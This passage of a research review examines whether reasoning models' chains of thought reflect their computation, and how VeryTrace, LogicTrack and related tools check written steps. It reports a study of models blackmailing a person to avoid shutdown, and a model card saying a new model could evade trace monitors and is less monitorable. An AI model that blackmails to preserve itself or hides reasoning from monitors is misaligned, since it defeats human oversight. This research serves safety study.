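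The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that readers do not get from the text. Some of this information may reflect how hard the question is, since the classifier already reached 79% after the first step. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the information to repair mistakes, and all four failed.

### Cutting and altering steps

In a second group of experiments, researchers change the trace and observe what happens to the answer. The simplest change is to cut the trace short and prompt the model for an answer, as *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) did. Accuracy hardly fell with three quarters of the trace, and nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct with only one quarter. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferred answer often settles in a single step, well before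 the trace ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence in the answer that the full trace had led to. They did this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second test shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest of the trace does not. The score is

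$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|a_1-a_0|+|b_1-b_0|\big)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the model's confidence with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the same when they are altered. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is 0.16.

A revision from May 2026 applies the test to newer models. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored at most 0.005, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". Some of them were self-checks. In one example, the model ignored a correct check after the experimenters altered the earlier steps, and gave a wrong answer. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced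 it.

This shows that a model can read the answer from a much shorter version of the finished text, but not that it could have written that version without the steps that Zhao and colleagues removed. A sentence that proposes a new approach may have no immediate effect on the answer but lead to the calculation that settles it 20 sentences later. The score misses this effect because the model has to answer immediately, and the removal test misses it because the later calculation is already in the text.

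### Resampling from a sentence

To capture such delayed effects, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the rest of the trace again. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used those in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place. They then compared the final answers by

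$$\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations with answer $a$ when the sentence is kept, and $p'(a)$ is the share when it is replaced. The sum is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If 80% of the answers are right with the sentence and 30% without it, and all wrong answers agree, the sum is 0.58.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace starts with the idea that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence that suggests checking the result another way could lead this trace to the right answer, even though the sentence contains no calculation.

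When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. When they resampled instead, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. Many calculations follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan, so replacing one changes little. The main results cover only 20 traces on ten problems, all from one distilled 14-billion-parameter model.

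A model may express the same idea again later even after a sentence is resampled, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive was therefore probably not the cause of the blackmail.

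### Inserted errors and filler

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted faults into the traces of nine open models. They used problems that all the models had solved, interrupted each trace at five points, and added material such as a wrong step, a made-up fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least reliably.

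The models needed extra text to recover. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, QwQ-32B's traces were on average 167% longer than the originals. The models often wrote "wait" and then returned to the problem. Adding that word by hand helped most when the inserted material was the start of an unrelated trace. In that case, the share of logic problems solved by a majority of continuations rose 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the position. Adding it after a wrong step raised the share by less than one point.

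Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style. This suggests that wording affects the answer in ways a summary of the content would not show. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the researchers reworded everything up to the interruption, while the other changes affected only the last step.

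Recovery does not prove that the models ignore their traces, since they corrected the faults by writing more text. Models may also find it easier to dismiss text from elsewhere than their own mistakes. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had almost no effect, while sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself wrote at that point had much larger effects. Experiments with handmade edits may therefore understate how much a trace matters.

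*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports a strong connection between steps and answers. The researchers replaced Qwen3-4B's internal representation of a written step with one for a different fact, and in 78.3% of 851 cases the answer changed to the one the new fact implied, compared with 9–13% when they changed random positions. Editing the text instead changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. This result is compatible with the many "decorative" steps on MATH, because a step that states a needed fact differs from one that repeats or rechecks something already in the trace.

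Replacing the whole trace with filler tests whether its words matter. Wei and colleagues found that dots did not help the models they prompted, but Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of those researchers, concludes that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Like the swapped maze traces, the 2024 result shows that extra tokens can help without describing the solution, though it does not show that dots could replace the trace on every problem.

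### When a task needs the trace

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, 48 in the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied. The model cannot do thousands of operations in a single pass if each depends on the one before, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes. Dots give it more positions at which to compute in parallel, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so the text of the dots cannot carry a result to later passes.

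This argument has two gaps. A model may have learned a shortcut or memorized the answer, in which case it doesn't need the long calculation. It could also record its intermediate results in a form that people cannot read. Still, on hard problems without a shortcut, the model must use something in the trace to reach the answer.

Work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cited in a 2025 METR post, shows that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. Hint experiments mostly test cases where the model doesn't need the trace, because choosing B after reading that a professor favours B requires hardly any computation. METR's earlier *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that people should treat the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, not as a narrative of the model's reasoning. A scratchpad can leave out many influences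 and still contain enough for a developer to notice a dangerous plan.

The effect of difficulty also depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, the influence of the written steps stayed about the same on questions with more steps. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, their influence fell as the number of steps rose, although editing the text still changed many answers. A hard question therefore does not make a trace trustworthy if the model is too weak to use its own steps consistently.

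### Access to traces in late 2026

Outsiders can rarely run these tests on the leading closed models. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. Users may see a summary, but it can omit a hint that the trace mentions, and resampling from the middle of a trace requires the raw trace. Most of the evidence above therefore comes from open models, many of them small.

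OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour from its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the card's finding that Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its trace under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research.

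Looped Transformers could further weaken the case for relying on traces. Such a model can send a token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. With this extra computation, it can solve harder problems before it has to write anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were concerned about OpenAI's reported use of the technique in Astra. They did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take it further.

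## VeryTrace, LogicTrack and the checking of written steps

A trace that leaves out what determined the answer can still contain a sound argument, which may be enough for someone who has to approve the answer. VeryTrace, from June 2026, and LogicTrack, from September, have a language model translate each step from ordinary language into a form that a program can at least partly check. When a check fails, the generator rewrites its trace or goes back to the faulty step. If this works, the same procedure makes answers more reliable and gives readers an argument they can inspect.

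### A right answer through a false step

Suppose that Ruth is Omar's mother, Omar is Lena's brother, and Lena is Sam's mother. Asked how Ruth is related to Sam, a model writes:

1. Ruth is Omar's mother.
2. Omar is the brother of Sam's mother, so Omar is Sam's father.
3. Ruth is the mother of Sam's father, so Ruth is Sam's grandmother.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false, because Omar is Sam's uncle. A validator that checks only answers would give this response full marks.

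Right answers reached through faulty reasoning can be common. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined how Search-R1, a model that looks up documents as it reasons, answered questions that require several facts. Human reviewers, guided by draft labels from a language model, found faulty reasoning behind 20% of the right answers on the HotpotQA benchmark, 44% on MuSiQue and 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) likewise criticizes such benchmarks for often rewarding right answers reached through flawed steps.

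### How VeryTrace checks a trace

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a program that changes a state, which is a list of variables and their values, such as a robot's position and direction. Each step cites the earlier facts it relies on, may change the state, and produces a claim.

The translation takes two calls to a language model. In the first, the model receives only the problem, not the trace, and lists the starting facts, assumptions and constraints. The trace therefore cannot lead the model to omit a constraint that the trace violates. In the second, the model turns the trace into typed steps, which the system then checks.

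| Part of the trace | What has to hold | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every premise is a given fact or an earlier claim | Program |
| Constraints written as formulas | They are true in every state, or in the last one | Program |
| Constraints in words | The same | Language model |
| Compute step | The formula gives the stated new value | Program |
| Assume step | The assumption is consistent with the problem | Language model |
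| Deduce step | The claim follows from its premises by the named rule | Language model |
| Conclusion | It follows from the earlier claims, taken as true | Language model |

A deduce step must name a rule, such as transitivity (if x = y and y = z, then x = z). Steps that fit no other rule use a catch-all called "direct deduction".

In the family problem, the program checks find no fault because the steps refer only to earlier facts and there is nothing to calculate. The check on the conclusion also passes, because the mother of Sam's father would be his grandmother. Only the check on the deduction in step 2, which a language model performs, can catch the error. If the model detects the mistake, the error report identifies step 2 and includes the explanation that a mother's brother is an uncle.

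The generator then writes a new trace with the report in its prompt. This can happen up to five times. If none of the checked traces passes, VeryTrace still returns the generator's last answer, which it has not checked.

### Results and extra tries

Zhong and colleagues tested three generators on 30 AIME 2025 problems, 300 tasks in which a robot must cross a grid, and CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relations in short stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

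| Generator and method | AIME 2025 | Planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.3 | 8.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with VeryTrace | 26.7 | 36.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct alone | 53.3 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct with VeryTrace | 80.0 | 78.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking alone | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking with Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
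| Qwen3-Next Thinking with VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

Chain-of-Verification is a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft. With Qwen3-Next Thinking as the generator, VeryTrace clearly outperforms it only in planning. VeryTrace solves one more problem on AIME and probably answers one fewer question correctly on CLUTRR, where the percentages fit a sample of 300 questions rather than the 1,048 that the paper gives.

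Qwen3-Next Thinking also did all the translating and judging, even when another model was the generator. Llama went from solving one AIME problem to solving eight when it received error reports from Qwen3-Next Thinking, which solves 25 by itself, so part of that gain may come from a stronger model's help.

Zhong and colleagues tested what the program checks contribute by replacing them with judgments by the language model. AIME accuracy fell to 83.3%, the same as with no checking at all. In planning, the average was 86.7%, compared with 90.3% for the full system in that test, so most of the gain survived without the program checks. On CLUTRR, the program had handled under 3% of the checks on constraints and calculations, so few checks were replaced.

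VeryTrace can write six answers to a problem, while the unaided generator writes one. The study did not test the generator with six tries and only a pass or fail after each. We can estimate the result of such a test from a separate set of solutions to grade-school problems, where the checker accepted 88.6% of correct solutions and 9.7% of faulty ones. If those rates held in planning and all tasks were equally hard, Qwen3-Next Thinking would reach 93% by trying again after each rejection. Differences in difficulty would lower this figure, but it is above the 89.3% that VeryTrace achieved, so the detailed error reports may have added nothing. For Llama, the same estimate is 31%, below the measured 36%, which suggests that the stronger model's reports did help Llama.

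For the planning tasks, the simulator that scored the answers could also have chosen among the extra tries. It is a sound checker and needs no translation. Zhong and colleagues report no running times or token counts, but they acknowledge that the computation required grows with the number of steps and can become high over repeated rounds.

### LogicTrack and the solver's verdict

VeryTrace checks a trace after it is complete, while *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the generator continues from it. The generator must write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation that supplies background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logical formulas for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

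Let $\Phi$ stand for the premises and the explanation, and $q$ for the conclusion. The solver tests whether

$$\Phi\land\neg q$$

can be true, meaning that the premises hold and the conclusion does not. If this is impossible, the conclusion follows. For step 2 of the family problem, $\Phi$ contains Brother(Omar, Lena) and Mother(Lena, Sam), and $q$ is Father(Omar, Sam). The solver easily finds a case in which $\Phi$ is true and $q$ is false, so the step does not follow. Unlike VeryTrace's check, this does not depend on whether a language model notices the mistake.

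But suppose the generator writes in its explanation that a mother's brother is a father. The translator adds this rule to $\Phi$, and the conclusion now follows. A contradiction in $\Phi$ would be worse still, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction. LogicTrack therefore combines the solver's verdict with a second score:

$$\text{SBR}=\lambda R_{\text{fidelity}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{verify}}$$

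$R_{\text{verify}}$ is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or cannot read the formulas after several translations. If the solver neither proves nor refutes the conclusion, the step earns partial credit. $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ is 1 if the formulas can all be true together, the premises come from the problem and the background knowledge is acceptable. Otherwise it is 0. GPT-4o-mini, which is prompted to be lenient, judges the last two conditions. The fidelity check would have to catch the false rule about uncles.

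LogicTrack passes a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the trace's average score stays at 0.5 or above. If the step fails, the generator receives feedback on what went wrong and rewrites the trace from that step onward. After two failed retries, LogicTrack keeps the version with the highest score and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that failed.

### More passed steps than right answers

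Hu and colleagues used eight sets of questions, including logic puzzles, school science and American tax law. The table shows averages in percent.

| Generator | Right answers, alone | Right answers, LogicTrack | Right and every step passed, alone | Right and every step passed, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 46.6 |
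| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 56.8 | 9.2 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 52.8 | 18.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 70.6 | 16.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 | 75.1 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

Accuracy rose by less than five points for every model except GPT-4o-mini, while the share of right answers with fully passed traces rose much more. But the same translator and solver were used to select steps for rewriting and to measure the result. Some of the improvement in passed steps may therefore come from retrying until a bad translation makes a faulty step pass. People would have to check a sample of the passed steps to find out how much, and the paper reports no such check.

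A comparison on the tax-law questions shows what each half of the score contributes.

| Score used | GPT-4o-mini, right answers (%) | GPT-4o-mini, steps not passed (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, right answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, steps not passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 32.6 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
| Fidelity only | 71.0 | 37.2 | 64.0 | 48.8 |
| Solver only | 73.2 | 15.8 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| Both | 73.2 | 10.8 | 63.6 | 9.9 |

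The fidelity score alone produced most of the accuracy gain for GPT-4o-mini and all of it for Llama, even though more of their steps failed the solver than before. So on these questions, most of the extra right answers did not require the solver. As with VeryTrace, no run used the same number of retries without checking, and Llama received feedback from a stronger model.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 traces, many of which contained a faulty step, a special backtracking token and a corrected step. Llama's accuracy without a solver at answering time then reached 68.1%, compared with the 56.8% it had achieved with the solver. But judging by the scores for the separate benchmarks, about 45% of its steps failed the check, compared with 42% for the original model. For Mistral, the share rose from 38% to about 47%. As with GRPO in the maze experiments, training improved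 the answers without making the written steps more valid. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from familiarity with the questions, because much of the training data came from the same benchmarks.

### Marking steps true or false

Both systems need a translation that a program can read. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, avoid this by using the right answer to infer which steps are true. Their method, Veracity Search, gives every step in a trace $z$ a mark of true or false. For a question $x$ with the known answer $y^*$, a set of marks $v$ scores

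$$R(v)=P(v\mid x,z)\,P(y^*\mid x,z,v)$$

where a language model supplies both probabilities. If a false step points towards a wrong answer, marking it false should make the right one more probable. The search changes one mark at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of marks.

On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the search got 91–96% of the marks right, depending on the model. The same models got at most 69% right when asked directly with the answer supplied. The search did worse on GSM8K, where it got 61–75% right.

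Users rarely know the right answer in advance, so Kim and colleagues trained a second model on the search's marks for 5,000 ProntoQA problems to predict those marks without the answer. In one test, they inserted errors into correct traces and negated the steps this model marked as false. Qwen3-8B then answered 87% of the problems correctly, up from 54% with the faulty traces. The improvement in reasoning was smaller when the models wrote the traces themselves.

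Most of the tests used inserted errors, which tend to lead away from the right answer, whereas the error in step 2 of the family problem leads towards it. Marking that step false removes the argument's support for "grandmother", so the known answer could push the search towards marking it true. Kim and colleagues' method may therefore be weakest when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer.

### Comparing steps with evidence

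Jeon and colleagues' system, GraphRail, checks whether the documents a model has retrieved support its claims. Small fine-tuned models extract facts such as (Omar, brother of, Lena) from the question, the documents and the reasoning. A program then compares these facts by how similar their wording is. It can label a claim grounded, unsupported or in conflict with the evidence. It can also report that the evidence for part of the question is missing or unused, or that this part is still open. When GraphRail audits a finished response, it compares each step only with documents that the model had retrieved before writing that step.

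GraphRail should mark step 2 as unsupported, because nothing in the story names Omar as Sam's father. By the same rule, it could mark a correct inference, such as the claim that Ruth is Lena's mother, as unsupported if no document states it.

Jeon and colleagues stress that GraphRail misses few faulty responses. On HotpotQA, a version with a 4-billion-parameter extractor flagged 96% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. But only 58% of the responses it flagged were faulty, close to the 55% rate among all responses. These figures imply that it flagged about 84% of the sound responses, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1-mini. GraphRail scores 94.3 on the paper's preferred measure, which gives most of the weight to catching faults. A rule that flags every response would score 97.8, and it would also beat GraphRail on the other two benchmarks. A GraphRail warning about a whole response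 is therefore of little use, although its labels for single claims may still help a reader find the errors.

The labels have also been somewhat useful as feedback during a search. They raised Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.8% to 46.4%, but lowered the accuracy of ReAct, another search method, on two of the three benchmarks. An audit takes one to five seconds per response.

### Errors in translation

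When AlphaProof proves a theorem, the proof is already in Lean, so a person only has to compare the theorem's statement with the original. VeryTrace and LogicTrack have to translate every step, so a mistranslation is more likely in a longer trace.

The check sometimes wrongly rejects a good step. Suppose the generator repairs the family argument by writing that Ruth is Lena's mother because Omar is Lena's brother. Most readers would accept this, but the solver would reject it because Omar and Lena could be half-siblings with different mothers. The step passes once the explanation adds that they share a mother. The rejection is useful because it reveals an assumption that the original problem left unstated.

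Other translation errors let bad steps through. A translator might write both "father" and "uncle" as "male relative". Step 2 then becomes a valid formula, although the sentence the user reads is still false. LogicTrack redoes the translation only when the solver cannot read the formulas, so the solver checks any readable formula, even one with the wrong meaning.

VeryTrace's separate reading of the problem guards against some of these errors, but the prompt for the second call weakens this protection by instructing the translator to add any assumptions that the trace states or relies on. If a trace assumes that a mother's brother is a father, that assumption can end up in the list the system uses to check the trace.

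Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effect of translation quality by having a language model rate 400 translations of planning traces from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where VeryTrace had judged the reasoning correctly and 7.55 where it had not. They see a direct association between translation quality and correct judgments, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the rating model may overlook the same errors as the translator. A translation rated between 7 and 8 may also contain minor omissions or additions, and a single missing constraint can change the verdict.

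### What an auditor can use

An auditor of the family answer would get more from the translated steps than from the original trace, because each claim comes with its premises and the unstated assumption about siblings is written out. If a program checked a doubtful step, the auditor can compare the step with its translation and rely on the program for the rest. On AIME, a program did 81% of VeryTrace's checks on calculations. On CLUTRR, nearly every pass was the opinion of another language model, which might make the same mistakes as the generator.

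VeryTrace and LogicTrack both return answers even when checks have failed, so the auditor also has to see the verdict. The systems could easily withhold those answers. But about half of the accepted solutions would still be wrong if only 10% of the generator's solutions were correct, assuming the error rates measured for VeryTrace on school problems.

None of these checks shows how the model arrived at its answer, because a valid step may have played no part in producing that answer, as in the hint experiments. VeryTrace and LogicTrack require the generator to lay out its steps in a set format, so with a reasoning model, the text they check is normally an explanation written after the reasoning trace. LogicTrack could not have checked GPT-5-nano's raw trace, because OpenAI does not publish it.

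Repair can widen this gap. After step 2 is rejected, the generator may keep the answer "grandmother" and write a better argument for it. The auditor can use the new argument to confirm that Ruth is Sam's grandmother, but would learn more from the rejected trace about whether to trust the same model with the next family. The system should therefore keep the rejected trace in the log.
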